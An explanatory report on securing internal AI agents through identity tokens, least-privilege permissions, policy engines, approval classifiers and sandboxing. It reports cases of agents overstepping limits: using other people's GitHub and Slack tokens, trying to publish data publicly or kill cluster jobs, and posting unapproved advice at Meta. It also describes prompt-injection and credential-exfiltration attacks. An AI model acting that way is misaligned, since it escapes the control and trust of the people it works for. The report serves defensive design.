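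SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two checks. The first verifies the machine. A helper program running on the machine sends a central server proof of the machine's identity. (SPIRE calls this program an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) On Amazon's cloud, the proof is typically an identity document that Amazon gives the machine, and the server checks with Amazon that the document is valid. SPIRE can use equivalent evidence from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

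The second check is on the program. When the AI agent's program requests an identity from the helper, the helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process. It looks up properties such as the process's user ID and file path, and compares them with entries that an administrator has registered. If they match, it gives the program an identity document, either a certificate or a token. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token in transit can reuse it.

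Workload identity proves that a known program is running on a known machine, but it doesn't show which instructions the program is following. An agent keeps the same identity after reading a malicious web page. Two agents that run the same program under the same user ID may also match the same entry, so a company that wants to tell them apart has to give them different properties.

The program now has one token for the engineer and one for itself, and it sends both to a token service. *RFC 8693* defines a standard way to do this, called OAuth token exchange. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to another system, and token exchange lets a program trade existing tokens for one that fits the next request. The program submits the engineer's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also specifies the system it needs to use and what it needs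 to do there.

The service checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows this agent to act for this engineer. If so, it issues a new token whose fields identify the engineer as the subject, the agent as the actor, and the monitoring system as the audience. The token also has an expiry time and a scope field, which might allow only reading logs. In Jones and colleagues' examples, the new tokens last a minute or an hour.

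The actor token is optional, however. If the program leaves it out, the service can issue only a token that identifies the engineer, and the monitoring system cannot detect that an agent is involved. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity and the token shows that it is acting for someone else. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, so it is safer than handing over the engineer's login. But as with a shared login, a company cannot use the logs to distinguish its agents' actions from its employees', even if it has adopted the standard.

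Finally, the monitoring system checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and was issued for it. It then looks up what the engineer and the agent are each allowed to do. The safest rule is to allow only what both may do. If the engineer may delete logs but the agent may only read them, the system refuses the agent's request to delete them. The system should record both names with the request.

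An agent's access can outlast the login it came from. Token exchange is a one-time event, and by default the standard does not cancel the new token when the old one is cancelled. If the company blocks an engineer's login at 10:05, a one-hour token issued at 10:00 may still work until 11:00. Implementers can make cancellations carry over to the new token, but Jones and colleagues leave that to each system.

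Long tasks have the opposite problem, because a six-hour run outlasts a one-hour token. The token service can issue a refresh token, which lets the program get new access tokens after the engineer leaves. But storing a refresh token in the agent's workspace puts a long-lived credential there again, and a thief who copies it may also be able to renew access. The risk depends largely on whether the service authenticates the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that in token exchange generally, without this check, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

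### Narrowing authority for subagents

An agent that has to search the logs of forty machines may start a subagent for each one. Giving every subagent a copy of the main agent's token is the simplest method, but it lets all forty write to the repository when each only needs to read one machine's logs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, argues that an agent should never pass its full authority to a subagent. It should give each subagent only the resources its part of the task requires, so that an attacker who takes over one subagent would gain little else.

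If the main agent has permissions *P*₀, its subagent has *P*₁ and that subagent's own subagent has *P*₂, the minimum requirement is *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀, meaning that permissions may stay the same or shrink along the chain but never grow. Requiring a strict subset, so that permissions shrink at every step, is a good default, but it is sometimes impossible, for instance when an agent hands its entire remaining job to a successor.

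Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent can be competent to use a database without being a good judge of which other agents should use it. In that case, it may have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

A program can use token exchange to trade a broad token for one with a smaller scope. The company has to set up the token service to refuse requests for a broader scope, because the standard leaves that policy to whoever runs the service. If each sub-agent in Anthropic's job-deletion incident had held a token that worked only on its own agent's jobs, the cluster would have rejected any other deletions, even with permission checks skipped at launch. This assumes that the cluster records which agent owns each job.

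The new token can also list the whole chain of agents, with the current one first and earlier ones nested inside. The standard requires the target system to treat the earlier agents only as history and ignore them when it decides on access. If a security team stops trusting one agent, the monitoring system can reject that agent's own requests, but it can't use this list to reject requests from its subagents. To block those, the team has to make the token service refuse the exchange or cancel the subagents' tokens separately. Tomašev and colleagues want tokens to become invalid along the whole chain as soon as a detector flags suspicious behaviour, which token exchange doesn't do by default.

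Giving each subagent a narrow token doesn't limit what the main agent learns. Forty subagents may each read the logs of a different machine, but the main agent receives what all forty report. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. Checking a list of permissions doesn't settle either question, because each read was allowed.

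### The confused deputy

In the *confused deputy* problem, someone who lacks access to a system acts through a program that has it. Tomašev and colleagues, who cite a 1988 paper by Hardy for the idea, worry that a malicious outsider or hostile text could lead an agent to misuse its valid credentials.

The problem can also arise without any hostile text. Suppose finance staff use an agent whose service account can read salary records. An engineer who isn't allowed to see those records asks the agent what a colleague earns. The database checks only the service account's permissions, so it returns the figure. Delegated access prevents this because the token identifies the engineer, so the database can deny the request.

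Delegated access protects less well against planted instructions. Suppose the engineer with the slow service is also allowed to publish releases, and the agent's token covers everything the engineer can do. The agent reads a bug report in which an outsider has hidden instructions to publish a modified package. If the agent tries to publish the package, every check succeeds, because the token is valid, the engineer is allowed to publish, and the agent is allowed to act for the engineer. The token doesn't record what the engineer asked the agent to do, so the checks can't detect that the engineer never asked for a release.

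A token that allowed only reading logs would have prevented the release, so narrow permissions are the main defence. For sensitive systems, Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting temporary access for each task, with human approval where appropriate. But NIST warns that if agents ask for approval too often, users get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. Companies should probably reserve these requests for actions as serious as publishing a release.

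### Credentials that an agent finds for itself

Agents sometimes obtain credentials that nobody meant them to have. Late in Claude Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic's staff tried several versions of it in their own work and reported surprising behaviour. The model's system card, a report on its pre-release tests, lists "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" among its findings and describes two cases.

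In one incident, a user asked the model to make a pull request on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The model couldn't because it wasn't logged in. It searched for credentials instead of asking the user to log in, found a misplaced GitHub token on an internal system and used it, although it was aware that the token belonged to someone else. GitHub's records would presumably attribute the pull request to that person, who may have known nothing about it.

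In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, the workplace messaging service, on the computer it was running on, and used it to post a question from its user's account to a knowledge-base bot in a public channel. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer but, as far as the description of the case shows, had not decided that it should write to colleagues under the user's name.

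Anthropic also ran an automatic monitor on about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, its coding tool. The monitor found occasional further cases of this kind, and cases where the model used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic doesn't give a rate. It saw no sign of systematic deception and considered the model about as trustworthy in internal use as its predecessor. In its sabotage report, Anthropic attributes such overeager behaviour to the simple goal of completing assigned tasks. That explanation fits both thefts well, since each served the user's task. It is only partly reassuring, because an agent can gain the same access whatever its motive.

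The company could have prevented both acts by letting agents read only the credentials it had issued to them for their current task. The model then could not have read the misplaced GitHub token and would have had to ask its user to log in. In the Slack case, the company would have had to run the agent in an environment without the user's token. It could also have provided a read-only search tool for the knowledge base, so that the agent had a legitimate way to do its job.

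Instructing the model not to take too much initiative is a weaker remedy. Anthropic found that prompting could correct some of this behavior in coding, and it changed Claude Code to reduce the problem. But prompting made no difference when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

### Brokers and short-lived tokens

The rule is easier to enforce if the agent's environment contains no credentials. A separate program called a *broker* can hold them instead. The agent sends the broker a request without a credential, such as "read these logs". The broker checks that the agent is allowed to do this, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns only the result. An agent that never receives the credential can't print it in a log, pass it to a subagent or give it to an attacker who asks for it in a planted instruction.

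Project Navi, a small company that commented on the NIST concept paper, proposes a design of this type for coding agents. It puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in three separate containers, which are isolated environments for running software. The design also includes requests for people's informed consent and temporary "leases" on particular abilities.

A broker limits key theft, but an agent under an attacker's control can still send it harmful requests. If the broker approves everything, it becomes a confused deputy itself. The company can stop this misuse by disconnecting the agent, whereas someone with a stolen key can keep using it from another machine. The broker is also an attractive target because it keeps many keys in one place. It can help with older systems that accept only a static key, by accepting a modern token from the agent and using the static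 key on the agent's behalf.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. An attacker can't reuse a stolen key once it has expired, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, a review for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects.

If an agent writes a 90-day key into a log file on the day the company issues it, and a thief copies it at once, the thief can use it for up to 2,160 hours. A one-hour token leaked the same way works for at most one hour. If the company notices the leak after three days and cancels the key immediately, the thief can use the key for only 72 hours, so the short-lived token makes less difference. Short lifetimes therefore help most when nobody notices the leak, which is quite likely for a key in an old log file.

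A token that lasts one hour may still give an automated thief enough time to copy a repository. Short lifetimes also offer little protection against a thief who controls the agent's machine and can keep requesting new tokens. NIST also recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This works only if the private key is stored somewhere safer than the token.

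Replacing a 90-day key with one-hour tokens means issuing 2,160 tokens over the same period, so the process has to be automated. The load on the token service is modest. If 30,000 agents each renew one token an hour, the service must issue about eight tokens a second. The greater drawback is that if the service fails, all the agents will lose access within an hour, and engineers will be tempted to paste in a permanent key to get them working again. Any key used as a stopgap needs an expiry date.

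### Standards for agent identity

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of two NIST centres working on this, asked for information about securing AI agents. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, replied with *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which came from its group that studies threats to agent identity. The foundation had published a white paper on the subject the previous autumn, announced in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025).

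The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a more practical project. Booth and colleagues wrote its concept paper in February 2026, and they aim to produce a practice guide based on working examples that the centre builds from commercial products. The project suits internal coding agents because software development is one of its three suggested uses and it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), which automates the creation and removal of accounts across many systems. SCIM is useful for withdrawing access because someone may have to close an agent's accounts on a dozen systems.

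The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November talk. NCCoE has released a summary of the responses. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as still soliciting comments, which the centre accepts on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".

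Engineers are trying to fill gaps in token exchange. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that OAuth has no consistent way to represent the agent in a delegated request across different types of token, or to show what kind of actor it is. A target system may therefore detect that someone is acting for the engineer, but not whether that actor is an AI agent, an ordinary program or a colleague. For longer chains, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the path from one exchange to the next. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they reveal to each system. Both documents are still drafts.

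An AI developer can give its internal agents separate identities and short-lived tokens on its own. It controls the identity provider, the machines and most of the target systems, so it can choose one token format and require it everywhere. Agreement between two companies is harder, because neither can inspect the other's machines or assume that the other follows the same rules.

Deciding what counts as the same agent is harder, even inside one company. Booth and colleagues ask which facts an agent's identity must include, and whether those facts should stay fixed or change with each task. Workload identity normally depends on the program and the machine. If a company replaces the model behind an agent with a more capable one, the program can keep its old identity and every permission people approved for the weaker model. Adding the model's version to the identity would let a target system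 require a new approval after each upgrade, but this would create a lot of work for a company that upgrades its models every few weeks. There is no agreed standard yet for when a new approval is worth that work.

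## Setting permissions for repositories, dashboards and data

Once a system has identified an agent, the agent's permissions must still be set. The easiest option is to give it the same permissions as the engineer who starts it. A hypothetical example shows how much access that gives the agent.

Suppose an engineer with five years at the company can read 400 code repositories, write to 60 of them and query 2,500 tables in the data warehouse, the company's central database for analysis. The engineer asks an agent to find out why a service starts slowly. The agent needs to read three repositories, write to one of them, and query two tables, which record startup times and recent releases. Because it inherits the engineer's permissions, it can also read 397 repositories and 2,498 tables that it doesn't need, more than 99% of what it can read.

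The engineer can remove most of this excess without knowing exactly what the task requires. A grant ten times larger, with 30 repositories and 20 tables, would still exclude 92.5% of the repositories and 99.2% of the tables. But these counts don't measure harm. One of the 20 tables might contain users' conversations, and the one repository the agent can write to might contain the release script.

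### From a task to a set of permissions

To apply least privilege, the engineer starts by listing the resources the task involves, including any that the agent's test jobs will use. For each one, the engineer decides separately whether the agent may read it, write to it, execute something on it, or approve changes to it. Many systems combine these rights in a single "developer" role, which is convenient for people who need all of them. The agent with the slow service needs much less:

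| Resource | Read | Write | Execute | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The service's repository** | Yes | Only the agent's own branch | Tests, in a sandbox | No |
| **Library and deployment settings** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Logs and metrics** | This service, past 14 days | No | Queries | No |
| **Two warehouse tables** | Yes, except columns that identify users | No | Queries | No |

The next step is to set the scope as narrowly as each system allows. A data warehouse may support limits on single columns, while a dashboard product may offer only "viewer" and "editor" roles for everything it displays. When a system's permissions are too broad, the company can put a narrower tool between the agent and the system. Google suggests this in the documentation for its agent-building kit and gives the example of a tool that permits queries only on specific tables. The limit works only if the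 agent has no other route to the database.

Each permission also needs an expiry date, separate from the token's. If a one-hour token renews automatically and the permission behind it never ends, the agent has standing access.

Before the first run, the engineer should use the agent's own credentials to try some requests that ought to succeed and some that ought to fail, such as pushing to the main branch or reading a payroll table. If a forbidden request succeeds, the permissions are wrong, even if the settings page looks correct. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, Google similarly recommends treating the rules that limit agents' actions as software contracts, with automated tests to confirm that the rules still work after a change of prompt or model.

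After the run, the engineer adjusts the agent's permissions and can remove any it never used. A refused request may mean that the agent lacked something it needed, or that it tried something outside its task. The engineer should also check what the agent did after each refusal, which a record of refusals alone would not show. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

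### Code repositories

Services that host code usually let a company protect a branch. The server then rejects any attempt to push to the branch directly, delete it, or overwrite its history with a force-push. Changes can enter only through a pull request that meets conditions such as passing tests and getting a reviewer's approval. A company can, for example, let agents write to branches whose names start with "agent/" and protect all other branches.

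These limits also reduce the harm from honest misunderstandings. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one laptop. If the server had let the agent delete only branches it had created, the mistake would have done very little damage.

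Someone other than the author, whether a person or an agent with a separate identity, should approve each change before it is merged. Any later edit should cancel that approval, or an agent could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one. A second agent counts as a separate identity, but it may overlook the same faults if it runs on the same model. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a separate safety check, on the grounds that people can review the edits through version control, but this justifies skipping the check only where someone does review them.

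The build pipeline, which automatically tests and packages code after each change, needs its own limits because it often holds secrets such as the key that signs releases. An agent that can't read the key directly may still be able to write a test that prints it, and the pipeline will run the test. The company should therefore withhold secrets from jobs that run on unmerged branches and require a person to approve changes to the pipeline's settings. The most critical repositories may need approval from two people.

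On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, agents write the pipeline's configuration, the release tools and the scripts that manage the repository. They can also merge their own work, so an agent could weaken the checks its code has to pass.

### Dashboards and logs

Lopopolo's team avoids most of the difficulty with shared dashboards, because the temporary monitoring system that Codex queries covers only Codex's own copy of the application. The system holds logs, metrics, and traces of how each request moves through the program. Codex makes a fix, restarts the application, runs the same workload and measures again. An engineer can ask it to make sure that no step in four important user journeys takes more than two seconds, and Codex can check this without access to production data.

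However, a private copy has no real traffic. If the service starts slowly only when thousands of users are waiting, the copy may start quickly and the agent will find nothing. The agent then needs production logs, which the company can limit to one service and a short period, with personal details and tokens removed. Some risk remains because logs contain text that outsiders wrote. A customer can type instructions for an agent into a form, and if the form causes an error, those instructions may end up in the log that the agent reads.

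Permission to edit a dashboard often includes permission to edit its alerts, so an agent that has to stop a noisy alert could raise the threshold instead of fixing the fault. Lopopolo's agents also write the files that define the production dashboards. The repository records those changes, but the people who rely on a dashboard should still approve changes to what it measures.

### Data warehouses and OpenAI's data agent

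OpenAI has an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data. When *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) described it in January 2026, the agent used GPT-5.2, and the data platform had more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. An employee types a question in Slack or another tool, and the agent finds suitable tables, writes and runs the queries, and tries again if a result looks wrong. It can also read the code that produces each table, search company documents and the web, and remember earlier corrections.

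The agent's access is "strictly pass-through", so employees can use it to query only the tables they already have permission to query. When an employee lacks access to a table, the agent reports this or uses other data that the employee is allowed to see. A separate retrieval service controls access to company documents.

This design prevents an employee from using the agent to see someone else's salary. OpenAI also doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions for its data warehouse, which ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* later put at 90,000 tables. VentureBeat reports that two engineers built the agent in three months, which would have been much harder if they had also had to decide who could see what.

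But the employee's access is only an upper limit. If a finance analyst asks how many people used ChatGPT last week, the agent can query every table open to that analyst, when one or two would be enough. The company could get closer to least privilege by having the agent propose a list of tables and then restricting its token to them for the rest of the session.

An agent that replaces a forbidden table with a permitted one could obey every access rule and still give the wrong figure. Xu and colleagues quote an employee who complains that many tables are similar, and that some include logged-out users while others don't. The agent lists its assumptions and links to the query results, so an employee who checks them can notice the substitution.

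Memory can also expose information that the access rules protect. Employees can save a correction for themselves or in a global memory. Most corrections are about things like how to filter a table, but a filter could contain the codename of an unreleased product, and a global memory could reveal it to people who can't open the table.

An agent that only analyses data rarely needs to change the source tables. The company can give it a separate area for its results, so a faulty query can't overwrite the originals. Anthropic's incident log includes a case where an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

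Narrow access can also make an agent work better. OpenAI's team first gave the data agent its full set of tools, but the overlap between them confused the agent. The team made it more reliable by restricting and combining some of the tools.

### Fixed rules and policy engines

Permissions can't prevent every harmful action, because an agent may need a permission that it can also misuse. For example, an agent allowed to delete its own test files could delete three of them or 30,000. Companies therefore also check individual actions as the agent attempts them.

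The simplest check is a fixed rule that allows a command, denies it or makes the agent ask. In Anthropic's Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. A fixed rule adds almost no delay and gives nobody a prompt to click through. The drawback is that people loosen rules that interrupt their work too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. It puts rules that allow any command at all at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which amount to nearly the same thing, at another 43%.

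A *policy engine* can take more of the situation into account. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes it as a mechanism outside the model that intercepts each action before it happens. The engine considers the action's risk, the context and possibly the agent's earlier actions, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. In the paper's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks about those between $100 and $500. An internal version might let an agent delete up to 20 of its own files, ask a person about larger deletions, and block the deletion of any shared database.

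Planted instructions can't change what such an engine allows, because it applies its rules without interpreting the text that misled the agent. In Google Cloud's example, an agent is supposed to set up a virtual machine but tries to delete all databases after a prompt injection. The engine blocks the deletion because its rules forbid it.

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write rules for a large range of actions, and that rules often miss context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted, or it may be data theft. Google Cloud has since adopted a design that addresses this weakness by checking an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent and plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Judging intent is less predictable than checking a price against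 a $500 limit, so a company should keep fixed limits for the most harmful actions.

### Approval by people and by models

Asking a person to confirm each action is the slowest control. If an agent starts a six-hour job at 11 p.m. and asks for permission at 11:20, it may wait until the engineer wakes up. People mostly don't read the requests carefully, which makes the delay harder to justify. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

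An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and during each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer at work, so the exact rate may be different for engineers. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to those differences, and it suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less useful.

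People are more critical of Claude's plans, and reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but a person who reads a plan can object to the agent's whole approach. The Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions. It is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. Edits within the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without this check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast version first decides whether an action looks suspicious, and only suspicious actions get a slower review with written reasoning.

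The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive the agent's tool results either, which keeps out most planted instructions. But it sometimes lacks relevant facts as a result. If the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

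In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the total only to 943, and the agent would have had to wait for a person's approval.

Auto mode did less well on mistakes from real work. Anthropic tested it at launch on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to a force-push.

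Auto mode causes little delay. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed after a block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person, or stop if it is running without a user interface.

Anthropic also reports three internal actions that auto mode stopped. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The last case shows the risk of letting agents decide on permissions, even for a routine administrative task.

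In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with Claude's permission checks off, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves.

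### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

Some permissions that are safe separately are dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because an attacker can then use prompt injection to steal data. Willison describes this flaw in a tool that connected agents to GitHub. The tool could read private repositories and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

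Developers can prevent this by removing at least one of the three. An agent that reads bug reports from the public could work without access to private code. An agent that needs both could run without any way to send data outside the company. Many ordinary functions count as outside communication. For example, loading an image from a website can leak a stolen password if the agent puts it in the image's address. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers prevent this kind of leak by stopping agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

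Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Its third property covers changing anything as well as communicating externally, so the rule also applies to an agent that could delete a database on an attacker's instructions. An agent may have any two of the properties within a session. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. This exception could easily become the weakest part of the rule, because the paid testers rarely noticed a dangerous command.

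Internal agents often come close to combining three properties that are risky together, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to change systems or send data out. OpenAI's data agent can read company data and search the web, and its search queries may send company information outside. The danger depends on how the search tool handles queries, which Xu and colleagues don't describe. A coding agent that reads private code, installs outside packages and pushes changes has all three properties unless the company restricts one of them.

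Filters that detect attacks are a weaker solution. Willison calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A research design called CaMeL is stricter. It turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text from an outside web page can't silently become a command. The company still has to decide in advance what each kind of data may be used for, which is easier for a routine report than for an investigation.

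### The incident at Meta

The three-way rule protects against attackers, but an internal agent can expose data even when no attacker is involved. In March 2026, The Information reported that a software engineer at Meta had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed its advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see internal data about employees and users that they were not authorised to see.

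Meta classified this as a Sev 1 incident, its second-highest severity level, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). A company spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled", and there was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

Separating read access from write access would have helped, because the agent had to read the question to analyse it but didn't need permission to post. If Meta had required the engineer to confirm the post, the engineer might have noticed the bad advice, or might have approved the post without noticing it.

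An employee exposed the data by acting on the agent's advice, so a list of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed the danger. An agent's advice can affect any system that its readers control. Once an employee decides to act on that advice, the best protection is a check on the action, such as a second review before anyone widens access to user data. An employee told The Information that other security problems also made the incident more severe, so the incident should not be attributed to the agent alone.

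### Permissions for open-ended research

Researchers can reasonably object that tight permissions would severely limit their work. If an agent investigating an unstable training run can read only what the researcher already suspects is relevant, it will mostly confirm or reject that suspicion. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) explains why the methods used on phones don't solve this. Permissions granted at installation come too early, and asking users to approve each item during the work leads to fatigue.

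The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only for the step that requires it. Díaz and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions should follow its purpose and the user's current intent, within a maximum that the agent can't raise by itself. For example, an agent investigating an unstable training run might start with access to the run's logs, then receive read access to one dataset for two hours after finding signs of corrupted data.

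A large developer can't have people approve all of these requests. If 30,000 agents each asked for one extra permission an hour, and each request took a minute to review, the company would need 500 people reviewing at all times. It therefore has to approve most requests automatically, which brings back the errors that rules and classifiers make.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether users would share a piece of personal data with an AI assistant, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Their study concerned consumers, but any system that copies people's decisions can match them closely without making access safer. For example, a program that approved every Claude Code permission prompt would agree with users 97% of the time and provide no protection.

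Withdrawing an agent's access to a dataset stops further reading, but data it has already read may remain in its working context, its memory or a file it has saved. To remove that data, the company has to end the session and delete the copies, which may also destroy the agent's progress.

The objection is strongest for read access to research code and experimental results, where the purpose of the work may be to find unexpected connections. A developer can reasonably grant this access broadly, especially if the agent has no contact with the outside world. The objection is much weaker for write access, because an agent can investigate an unstable training run without permission to restart it and can test most of its ideas on a copy.

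## Isolating the machines and networks where agents run

A read-only token for logs limits what an agent can do in the monitoring system, but not what it can do on the machine where it runs. If the agent fixing the slow service runs on an engineer's laptop, it can also open the engineer's other projects and saved keys, and connect to any server the laptop can reach. Isolation blocks this access, even to credentials that everybody has forgotten about.

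Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, explains why isolation has become more urgent. A year earlier, the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May, such access was routine. Better models and safeguards make failures rarer, but wider access increases the damage that one failure can do (its "blast radius"). Anthropic limits this damage through the environment where the agent runs, because training and classifiers only change what an agent tends to do.

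### From a laptop to a separate cluster

An agent that runs directly on an employee's laptop can access everything the employee's account can. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the employee had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the connection or the agent's access to the credentials file.

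An operating-system sandbox adds some limits without moving the agent off the laptop. In Claude Code's version, the agent can read files but can write only inside its workspace, and has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, since the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. But if the agent can read a file of keys, the keys are safe only while the network stays closed.

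A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but it normally shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers. A flaw in the kernel may therefore let a program take over the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program trying to escape also has to break through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A separate cluster adds more isolation because it has its own machines, network and administrator accounts.

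| Environment | What it keeps apart | What can still connect the agent to other things |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee's laptop** | Very little | The employee's files, saved logins and network |
| **Operating-system sandbox** | Files outside the workspace (from changes) and the network | Readable files and the laptop's kernel |
| **Container** | Files and processes | The machine's kernel |
| **Virtual machine** | The kernel as well | The hypervisor, and any folders or networks the company attaches |
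| **Separate cluster** | Machines, networks and administrator accounts | Any service that both clusters use |

The company also has to decide which parts of the agent to run inside the isolated environment. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help fix it. Anthropic then moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. It says this change had minimal effect on security. Credentials also stay outside, much as they do with a secret broker.

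Stronger isolation makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A developer that moves its internal agents into virtual machines therefore also needs sensors inside those machines. Without them, it may contain an agent more tightly but take longer to notice misbehaviour.

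### Limiting files

In any of these environments, a company can choose which folders the agent sees and what it can do in each. Cowork offers read-only access, full read and write access, and a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. The agent working on the slow service could have full access to its own copy of the repository, read-only access to the deployment settings, and a results folder where it can add measurements but not delete earlier ones.

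These limits have to be in place before the agent's software opens anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. Anthropic fixed them by making the software wait for that confirmation. An internal agent that opens an outside contributor's code needs the same precaution.

Planted instructions can survive in files that last between tasks, such as an agent's notes. If the company deletes the container after each task, it removes these instructions but also loses any useful notes.

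### Network limits and shared services

Developers usually block all outgoing traffic except to an *allowlist* of destinations that the agent may contact. An allowlist can permit more than it appears to. Cowork's had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product doesn't work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The network check allowed the upload because the service was on the list.

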